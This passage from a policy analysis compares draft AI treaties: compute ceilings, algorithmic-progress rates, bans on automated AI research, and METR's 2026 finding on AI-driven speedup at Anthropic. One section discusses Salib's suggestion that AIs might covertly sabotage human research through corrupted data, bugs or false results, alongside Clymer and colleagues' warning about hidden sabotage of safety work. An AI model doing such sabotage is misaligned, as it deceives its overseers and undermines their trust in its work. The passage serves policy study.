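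Rules that depend on human approval also weaken as the volume of work grows. A chart in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on Anthropic's June essay, shows code output per person reaching eight times its earlier level by 2026. An engineer who once spent an hour a day checking code would need the whole working day to check the new volume with the same care. In practice, the engineer would read less closely or have another AI check the code, and the company could still report that a person had approved every change.

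The larger difficulty is that the activity takes place inside companies. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether a person or a model chose an experiment. Inspectors could learn that only from the company's records and staff, which requires far more access than counting chips. Brakel reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site inspectors in September. Such inspectors would help with companies that cooperate, but not with a secret government laboratory, which a search for chips might at least find.

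A large developer could also avoid a restriction on self-improvement by outsourcing the research. A small firm that trains no leading models could rent access to one, use it to look for better algorithms and sell the results to the developer. Neither firm alone would have a system that literally improves itself, although the two together would. A law could cover this arrangement by applying to anyone who uses AI to improve frontier models, but it would then apply to many more people, including university researchers.

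Restricting recursive self-improvement could also hinder safety research. A strict rule would probably have stopped Anthropic's experiment with agents that do safety research, but an exemption for such work would be easy to abuse because safety methods can also make models more capable. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that some critics think fears about recursive self-improvement are unrealistic and that acting on them would sacrifice much of the good AI can do.

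These objections are strongest against an activity rule used alone. A limit on automated research could restrain the few companies that can already do it, and chip monitoring could make a secret project harder to carry out. Brakel's combination of immediate pressure and later hardware checks therefore makes more sense than either measure by itself, though Brakel gives no detail on how the pressure would work.

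### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

Limits on self-improvement might matter less if AI systems had their own reasons to avoid it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (May 2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that they would, because a more capable successor would threaten the original AI for the same reasons that it would threaten people. The successor might have different goals, and it would be better at pursuing them. Salib's argument challenges the usual view that a capable AI would try to improve itself because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more ability.

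Copying the original's programmed objective into the successor would not solve this, because an AI does not necessarily learn the goal that its developers reward. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, because it had learned to value the keys themselves. An AI's real goals lie somewhere in its billions of parameters, where neither people nor the AI can easily find and copy them.

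An AI's behavior would then depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and giving a successor the right goals. Salib thinks they will probably arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with the wrong goals is dangerous, very few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would therefore see the danger and hold off on improving itself until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would level off at about human level for a time, "at least if the AIs have any say".

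The argument assumes that an AI has goals and would try to preserve them. A model that only carries out its current task might not care what its successor values. Holding back is also a poor strategy for an AI that expects people to replace it anyway, because helping design its successor would give it some influence over the successor's goals.

Salib's argument barely applies to research that people order. In a footnote, Salib excludes AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals and that people use to improve other AI, which Salib calls "a serious danger". People could also lose the benefit of the AI's caution by pushing capabilities to superhuman levels themselves, for instance by letting millions of human-level AIs work together, which is close to what AI companies now hope to do. The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic does not refute Salib, because people set the goals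 there, but it shows that AI research can speed up without any AI deciding to improve itself. A ban limited to AI that improves itself on its own initiative would not cover this research.

An AI might still resist orders. Salib suggests that AIs could slow human research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results, and that this might save people from building a superintelligence. Clymer and colleagues list much the same behaviour among the dangers of automated research. An AI that secretly sabotages work on capabilities could also sabotage work on safety, and a company that could not detect the sabotage would not know which work was affected.

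## The compute ceilings compared

These plans ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The table gives the limits in the four plans that set several. The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals.

| | ControlAI's treaty draft, 2023 | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | MIRI's draft, 2025 |
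|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Training regulated or monitored above | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Post-training | No separate limit | Licence needed if it adds capability | Counts towards the model's total | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Speed banned above | No limit | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second | No fixed limit |
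| Smallest cluster covered | "Large concentrations" of chips | 10^17 FLOP per second, about 100 H100s | 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s | More than 16 H100s |
| Who may change the limits | A yearly conference of states, later an agency | The regulator's board of experts | An international agency | The United States and China together, or the Director-General for 30 days |

Other proposals set fewer thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list only one for a 2025 plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and co-authors, a ban above 10^25 FLOP. Bilge's treaty would cap everyone at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let the safety institutes set the threshold.

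The two plans with the high training ceiling also limit computing speed. The two with the low ceiling set no numerical speed limit, but MIRI's draft lets the coalition's technical body restrict how fast chips run if that helps inspectors tell permitted inference from forbidden training.

### Chips, time and money

Scher and colleagues convert their limits into training time on 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 8-bit FP8 format, and they assume a training run achieves half of that, so 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP would take 7.3 days and 10^24 would take two years.

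The next table applies the same assumptions to the other limits and to larger clusters. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The table scales up its costs from MIRI's figure of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, which assumes 2025 rental prices.

| Training run | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Colossus 2 | Cost of computing |
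|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 hours | 10 seconds | Under a second | $1,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 1.7 minutes | 7 seconds | $10,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 17 minutes | 1.1 minutes | $100,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 2.8 hours | 11 minutes | $1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 28 hours | 1.9 hours | $10 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,000 years | 117 days | 7.8 days | $1 billion |

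The times for large clusters are minimums, because it is much harder to keep 1.5 million chips busy on one run than to keep 16 busy. Even so, an inspector who learned of a forbidden run at Colossus 2 an hour after it began would probably be too late to enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but would have about a week to enforce a ceiling of 10^27.

A rule about clusters supports a rule about training if any cluster too small to be covered would take a very long time to reach the training limit. A cluster just under MIRI's cluster limit would take two years to reach its training limit. In *A Narrow Path*, a data centre just under the licensing level would need 3.2 years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which its owner would also need a training licence. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a cluster just under 10^18 FLOP per second could reach the reporting level for training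 in only 116 days, which is not unusually long for a training run.

As prices fall, more people will be able to afford such clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, will cost about $150,000 in 2028.

A cluster that is too slow to train a leading model may still be able to run one. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) says the parameters of the top open models take up around one terabyte, so such a model could just fit on a cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit too. None of the four plans limits memory, although Barnett suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters as a defence against training spread over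 many sites.

### Where existing models fall

MIRI's reference point, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on remarks that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative.

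By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. Grok 4 followed that July with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list. That is 500 times MIRI's ceiling but half of Aguirre's.

The size of the leading runs in 2026 is much less certain, because companies rarely publish it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025 and would now be close to 5 × 10^27. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a forecast of about 2 × 10^28 for a model in 2028. If either figure for 2026 is roughly right, the ceilings of 10^27 would now forbid the largest new models.

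Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that the extra FLOP did not make Grok 4 clearly the best model because xAI lacked its rivals' better algorithms.

### What better methods do to a ceiling

Suppose that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a training run of C FLOP can then do what used to take:

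C × g^t

MIRI's draft uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3). At that rate, after three years a training run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what previously took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the scale of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To keep the same margin, officials would also have to divide the limit on unmonitored chips by 27, from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100.

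Newer estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Among open models, and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Their estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them.

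Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of the recent estimates. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, then combines the trends using subjective weights. It estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability halves every two months.

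The lowest rate in the table below comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)*. According to Epoch AI, the paper's results imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP.

| Yearly gain | What a run of 10^24 FLOP matches after three years | The 16-chip limit after three years | Time until that limit falls below one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 H100s | 3.5 years |
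| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.6 of an H100 | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 10^27 FLOP | 1/60 of an H100 | 14 months |
| 60-fold | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 1/13,500 of an H100 | 8 months |

At the tenfold rate, three years would erase the difference between MIRI's ceiling and Aguirre's. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall to roughly the speed of a games console. The last row is an extrapolation and probably a poor basis for planning, but even one year at that rate would make a limit ineffective if officials review it only once a year.

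These rates are weak evidence for a precise schedule. Epoch AI notes that the published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once their error margins are included. Many are based on a few models whose training compute outsiders had to guess. Some also falsely assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. A critic calculated that this assumption could make one of the estimates up to nine times too high. Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

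Even so, the gain is probably several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from such comparisons that progress was two- to fivefold a year.

A treaty would also change the rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. In one of its experiments, replacing an older type of network with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A ceiling that kept training runs small would therefore hold back some of the gains from better algorithms. However, the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to get its results for large runs.

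Better data may matter more than better algorithms, and a compute ceiling does less to stop improvements in data. Developers now filter their training data heavily and use existing models to write more of it. They could continue under a ceiling unless a research ban stopped them.

MIRI published its draft a year ago. To restore the margin the draft had then, the ceiling would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at the threefold rate, 10^23 at the tenfold rate, or 1.7 × 10^22 at the sixtyfold rate. The last figure is barely above the level at which MIRI's inspectors would start to monitor a run.

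Frequent reviews would help limit how much AI abilities grow under a fixed ceiling. Heim and Koessler recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. At the tenfold yearly rate, two months of progress would be equivalent to raising the ceiling by about 50%, compared with 900% for the year between conferences in Miotti's treaty. None of the four plans makes the ceiling fall automatically, so governments would have to agree on each reduction.

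### No ceiling comes from evidence about AI research

The plans are meant to stop AI before it takes over AI research, but none of their compute ceilings is based on tests of when a model can do that work. Miotti and Wasil set their ceiling near the size of ChatGPT, and Scher and colleagues set theirs a little below DeepSeek-V3. Both are safety margins measured from models that people had already used without disaster. Aguirre's ceiling was above every model at the time, so it left no margin below the frontier.

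To base a ceiling on evidence, testers would start with models whose training compute is known. They would measure how much AI research each could do without help and find the model with the least training compute that passed an agreed level, such as Clymer and colleagues' threshold of being worth more than half of a laboratory's researchers and engineers. Officials would then set the ceiling well below that model's training compute. They would need figures that companies now keep secret, and they would have to repeat the tests as methods improved. The tests would also have to allow plenty of inference compute, or the ceiling would be too high.

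A rough version of this calculation can use the guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5. It assumes that a model of this size can do a large part of AI research and that methods continue to improve. A developer could then train an equally capable model under MIRI's ceiling after about six and a half years at the threefold rate, three years at the tenfold rate, or 21 months at the sixtyfold rate. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would delay the developer by three months at most. The inputs are uncertain, but the difference between the ceilings is so large that better inputs would be unlikely to reverse the comparison.

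This is a reason to prefer the lower ceiling if the goal is to prevent automated research, but it does not show that 10^24 FLOP is low enough. Barnett warns that there are no clear "points of no return" and that governments may recognise a dangerous threshold only after AI has passed it.

### Criticism of FLOP as a measure

Researchers have observed a link between computing power and ability, but no scientific law guarantees it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that some researchers, including Sara Hooker, therefore consider FLOP too weak a proxy for risk and want thresholds that combine several measures. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b supports their view, because a rule based only on FLOP would treat the two models alike.

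Reasoning at run time lets a model do more than its training compute would suggest. Ord gives the example of a 10^24 FLOP model performing like one of 10^27. Barnett's partial defence is that if a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. This defence would not help if a small cluster were enough, or if inspectors could not tell dangerous inference from ordinary use.

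Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is a lower-compute way around a ceiling. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. If that ratio held for today's models, a run of 10^24 FLOP could reproduce most of what a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can do. The saving may not carry over, because DistilBERT was a small model with limited abilities. Aguirre's way of counting compute would prevent this workaround, but someone would first have to prove where the training data came from.

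Post-training is cheap as well. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 with 1% of its pre-training compute, the share Heim and Koessler give as typical, would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in about three weeks for some $30,000. They also estimate that improvements made after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute, which would put the result on a par with a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's draft would require approval for such a run because it exceeds 10^22 FLOP, but the cluster would be too small for routine monitoring.

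### The defence of FLOP as a first filter

Defenders of FLOP thresholds mostly accept these limits, which is why Heim and Koessler recommend them only as a first filter. The alternatives in *International Agreements on AI Safety* are also harder to use:

- The number of parameters rises with training compute, but outsiders can monitor it less easily.
- Nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data, though the group behind *A Narrow Path* considers measures of data promising.
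- Architecture and training algorithms are hard to express as a number.
- Capabilities are closest to what matters, but developers cannot reliably predict them before training. PauseAI nevertheless includes in its threshold any model that its developer expects to outperform GPT-4.

This is a good defence of the lower limits in the table, where exceeding the limit leads to a report, a licence application or an inspection. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost some time and money. The defence is weaker for the bans, because they forbid a model on the basis of FLOP alone.

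MIRI's exemptions let officials allow some large models that they consider safe. But officials have no way to catch an unexpectedly dangerous model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, because nobody outside the company that trained it would have a reason to test it.

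## What each text would forbid, tested on six research activities

Each text's definition of what it restricts determines whether a company may let AI do its research. The table applies four texts to six activities, assuming the company works in a country that has adopted the text in full. For *A Narrow Path*, the table also uses ControlAI's 2025 filing, which explains the ban on AIs improving AIs.

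An asterisk marks an answer inferred from a text's general wording because the text does not address the activity directly. In MIRI's draft, "restricted" research is research that officials would either monitor or ban.

| Activity | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer has a model write training code | Unclear: depends on what counts as "improving" an AI | Allowed if the code uses known methods* | Allowed* | Allowed* |
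| A model produces or grades another model's training data | Forbidden* | Approval needed above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed* | Allowed, but the computing counts towards the new model's total |
| AI agents find a more efficient training method, with every run below the ceiling | Forbidden | Restricted if the saving is "dramatic", otherwise unclear* | Allowed* | Approval needed for the agents, not for the research* |
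| A model designs a faster AI chip | Probably allowed* | Restricted | Allowed* | Allowed* |
| Thousands of copies of an existing model do AI research by inference alone | Forbidden* | Restricted if they study training methods, unclear if they study prompts and tools* | Allowed* | Approval needed for the agents, not for the research* |
| An AI tool tunes a medical-imaging model | Forbidden if the tool is a language model, allowed if people wrote it by hand* | Allowed below 10^22 FLOP, approval needed above it unless officials grant an exemption | Allowed* | Allowed |

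The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would treat all six activities the same way because it has no rule about research. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, it would regulate the "development" of models above a compute threshold, so a company could use a model for any of the six unless an audit went badly.

### Training code and training data

Under MIRI's draft, writing code for the engineer would not count as a training run, because Article II defines one as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters". For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show officials the code, whether a person or a model wrote it. Officials would also agree in advance on the small changes the developer could make during training, so a model could not freely rewrite the code mid-run.

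*Keep the Future Human* allows the request too, but it counts a larger model's training toward the total of any model distilled from it. If the same rule applies to code, a new model inherits the training total of the model that wrote its code. If one model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP wrote the code and another trained with the same amount wrote the data, the new model would reach the ceiling of 10^27 before its own training began, however small it was. Aguirre presumably does not intend this. An engineer could avoid it by making a "significant change" to the code, which restarts the count.

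The texts differ more on training data. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would forbid using a found system to grade another model's answers during training, because the grading helps change that model's parameters. Companies also use graders to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. The ban would probably stop this too, because its wording does not distinguish between making a model more capable and making it better behaved.

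In MIRI's draft, Article II lists "data curation" and "data generation" among the methods of AI development. A developer who trained a model on AI-written data would therefore need approval above 10^22 FLOP, and the method would have to be on the approved list. It is less clear whether the computing that produced the data counts towards the ceiling. Suppose a model with 405 billion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a new model with 10 billion parameters:

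- Writing the data takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total.
- Training on it takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

The training alone is well below the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but training and data generation together exceed it. Article II counts only computation that optimises parameters, so generating the data beforehand probably doesn't count. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and learns from them in one process, so the writing probably would count. If both readings are right, a developer could lower its counted total by generating data before training instead of during it.

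### A more efficient training method

Only two of the four texts restrict the search for better training methods, though all four are meant to prevent something close to it. *A Narrow Path* forbids it because the agents are found systems and their work improves other AIs. MIRI's draft restricts it if the new method would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing power needed.

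A company could not know in advance whether its search was legal under MIRI's wording, because that depends on how good the result is. If the agents found fifteen methods that each cut the computing needed by 5%, the company could report them one by one and argue that none was dramatic, even though together they would cut it by more than half. Officials could choose to count the savings together.

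Aguirre expects progress to run away once AI systems are as good at AI research as people, and writes that "Arguably, that runaway has already begun." Yet *Keep the Future Human* has no rule against AI systems searching for training methods. Autonomous expert agents would need an approved safety case before deployment, but after that they could look for such methods as freely as for new drugs. It is also unclear whether using them only inside the company counts as deployment.

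This is partly because Aguirre separates development that states should prohibit from development they should manage. *Keep the Future Human* says the first category is primarily a runaway to superintelligence, and that its definitions should be "as crisp as possible". Because a number of FLOP is crisp and "AI research that leads to a runaway" is not, the plan prohibits what inspectors can count and leaves the research that might start the runaway to the more flexible rules.

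### Thousands of copies doing research

The training ceilings do not apply if the copies run without training anything. *Keep the Future Human* would first pause "new AI training runs" that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, which would leave the copies running. Its separate limit on speed would also allow them, since 5,000 copies working at human speed would not reach even the reporting threshold.

*A Narrow Path* probably forbids this work, but the company could argue that a copy that only proposes a better algorithm has not yet improved any AI. The human engineer who uses the proposal to train a model makes the improvement, and the ban does not apply to people. ControlAI would surely reject that argument, since it wrote the ban to stop companies from handing their research to AI. A regulator would have a stronger case if the law also explicitly covered research that leads to an improvement.

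MIRI's draft covers copies that look for a new training algorithm, but it may miss copies that look for better prompts, tools and ways of dividing up their work. Article II's definition of AI methods excludes any that leave a model's parameters unchanged, "such as prompting". This exclusion makes sense for ordinary users, who should not need permission to write a better prompt, but less sense for a laboratory where thousands of copies spend months making the whole group better at research. Only Article VIII's general test, whether research would "materially advance toward ASI", might still cover that work.

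The Conditional AI Safety Treaty handles this case least well. If a safety institute examines the model and finds that its skill at AI research poses an unacceptable risk, *International Agreements on AI Safety* would require the states to make sure that the model's "development is paused". Read literally, this stops further training but not use, so the copies could continue the work that alarmed the institute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten probably meant to stop dangerous use as well. If so, the legal text would need to include that requirement.

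### A faster AI chip

Only MIRI's draft restricts chip design. *A Narrow Path* bans AIs from improving AIs, which doesn't cover chip design because a chip is not an AI, although someone could argue that a faster chip improves every model that runs on it. Under *Keep the Future Human*, a company could use the new chip but would have to obey the same limits on training and speed, because a FLOP counts the same on any chip.

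MIRI's clause on the "Design of more performant or more efficient AI chips" does not include "significantly" or "dramatically", unlike its clause on training methods. It would therefore cover the design of a chip that used 1% less electricity, while the training clause probably would not cover a method that used 1% less computing power. The chip clause applies equally to an AI and a human engineer.

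The definition of an AI chip broadens the restriction further, because it includes "GPUs, TPUs, NPUs, and other AI accelerators". GPUs are the graphics processors in gaming computers as well as data centres, and NPUs are the small AI processors in many phones and laptops. Read literally, the restriction could cover designing next year's phone processor. Scher and colleagues probably don't want that result, since they hope their research limits will cause "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". They note that an annex would have to define AI chips more precisely. Until it did, a phone company would depend on officials agreeing that its chip neither brought ASI closer nor made the agreement harder to verify.

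### Tuning a medical-imaging model

Medical imaging should be the easy case, because *Keep the Future Human* and MIRI's draft both treat narrow tools differently from general ones. *Keep the Future Human* places image-recognition systems well "within the Gates", meaning far below its limits on computation. MIRI's draft permits and encourages research on medical diagnostics.

*A Narrow Path* makes no such distinction in its ban. Its exemption depends on how people made the tool, not on what the tool is for. A hospital could improve its AI scanner with a program that tries thousands of settings and keeps the best, because people wrote that program by hand. The plan would forbid the hospital from using a language model for the same job, because that would be using a found system to improve another AI.

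MIRI's draft can also restrict more than its medical exemption suggests. Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are the settings that control how a model learns, and much of tuning consists of choosing them. Suppose a university hospital tries 1,000 combinations and trains the model with 2 × 10^19 FLOP each time. If the whole search counts as one run, it uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about two weeks on 16 H100s. The hospital would then need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present.

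Officials could avoid this by granting medical technology a presumption of approval, which Article IV allows but does not require. Scher and colleagues also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and list image recognition among the "obviously-safe" systems it should exclude.

### System, activity, result or computing power

These answers depend on what each rule regulates. A rule about a system, such as a safety case for autonomous agents, is easy to apply before work starts because the developer can have the system assessed once. But the same language model can both tune a scanner and design a training algorithm. Approving the model gives little assurance about its work on training algorithms, and banning it would also stop it from tuning scanners.

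*A Narrow Path* restricts both a type of system and an activity by forbidding found systems from improving AIs. Limiting the ban to found systems creates a risk that Scher and colleagues tried to avoid in their own draft. They worry that an agreement covering only machine learning would push researchers towards other kinds of AI that "don't technically meet the definitions". *A Narrow Path* would exempt a hand-written AI that was good at AI research. Nobody has built a hand-written AI that comes close to today's language models, so for now this gap matters less than the hospital's problem.

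Rules about results, such as MIRI's test of a "dramatic" saving and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty's test of "unacceptable risk", target the harm most directly. Such rules can work where engineers can estimate the result. *International Agreements on AI Safety* gives the example of American nuclear regulators, whose goal is that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of how likely a new training method is to lead to superintelligence.

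Computing power is the easiest of the four to put in a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over how to interpret looser language, and the argument over the word "improve" shows why that matters. But a limit on computing power applies only to the amount used. It cannot distinguish the agents looking for a better training method from the hospital's tuning program, and in these examples the hospital is more likely to exceed it.

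MIRI's draft comes closest to stopping automated AI research while leaving other uses alone, because it restricts work by subject and exempts particular applications. However, its wording is vague, so officials would have to interpret it case by case. *A Narrow Path* is more definite about the research that matters most, but it would also forbid the hospital's language model.

### If people did the same work

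Replacing the AI with human researchers helps show what each text restricts. Under *A Narrow Path*, every forbidden activity in the table would become legal. A company could hire 1,000 people to look for the training method that its AI agents may not look for, then use it in any training run its licence permits. Under MIRI's draft, no answer would change, because its research limits apply to both people and machines.

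The two bans therefore protect against different dangers. ControlAI's would keep people in charge of AI research but let them continue making algorithms more efficient, which weakens any fixed ceiling. MIRI's would slow algorithmic progress whether people or AI did the research, but it would let a company hand its entire research department over to AI as long as the department worked only on permitted subjects.

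Human direction also matters in a weaker sense, when AI does the work but a person is in charge. The narrower phrase in ControlAI's filing, "autonomous self-improvement", and the restarting count in *Keep the Future Human* both give a company a reason to keep a person involved. Neither text specifies how much that person must understand or decide, so a company could technically comply with either by having someone choose from a list of plans that the agents wrote.

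### What the developer intends

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* mostly forbid activities regardless of the developer's purpose. MIRI's draft considers purpose in several places, including its exemption for safe applications and its restrictions on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the FLOP limits. But Scher and colleagues did not want the main ban to depend on intent. They compare it with the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That wording would not stop someone from making such a weapon by accident, and they want to prevent accidental superintelligence too.

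For training, Scher and colleagues rely on the presumption in Article II that anyone who breaks the "limits" in Article IV without authorisation is trying to build ASI. The hospital that ran its search without asking for approval would have broken a requirement of Article IV. If "limits" includes the approval threshold as well as the outright ceilings, the agreement would treat the hospital as if it were trying to build ASI. The wording permits that reading, but a narrower one that covers only the ceilings seems fairer and is probably what they meant.

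The presumption that a superintelligence is being built does not apply to the thousands of AI copies doing research by inference, because they break no limit in Article IV. Even if they were designing a superintelligence, in violation of Article VIII, another state would need credible evidence of that aim before it could take Protective Actions. The burden of proof is therefore heavier in the more dangerous case. Extending the presumption to restricted research would correct this, but a student who accidentally discovered a better training method would then be presumed to be building a superintelligence, and would have good reason not to report the discovery.

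## Detecting and stopping violations when existing models already do AI research

MIRI's draft permits inference because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research very far. Evidence published in November 2026 makes that assumption hard to defend. It also creates a practical problem for every draft, because inspectors have much better ways to recognise training runs than research.

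### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but used free tokens from Anthropic for its data analysis.

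METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is that since October 2025 the models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals do.

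METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

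A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Better models come from more training compute as well as from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C). If the two matter equally, then:

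speed of discovery = (L × C)^(1/2)

With C unchanged, L must rise four- to ninefold for discovery to go two to three times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside. That would help more than having ten times the staff, because large teams get in one another's way. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

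METR's other evidence that month came from public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially in the update, which adds much longer tasks. The models do worse where success is hard to score. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

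### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic can reach the automated research threshold in its safety policy in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold the second way. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

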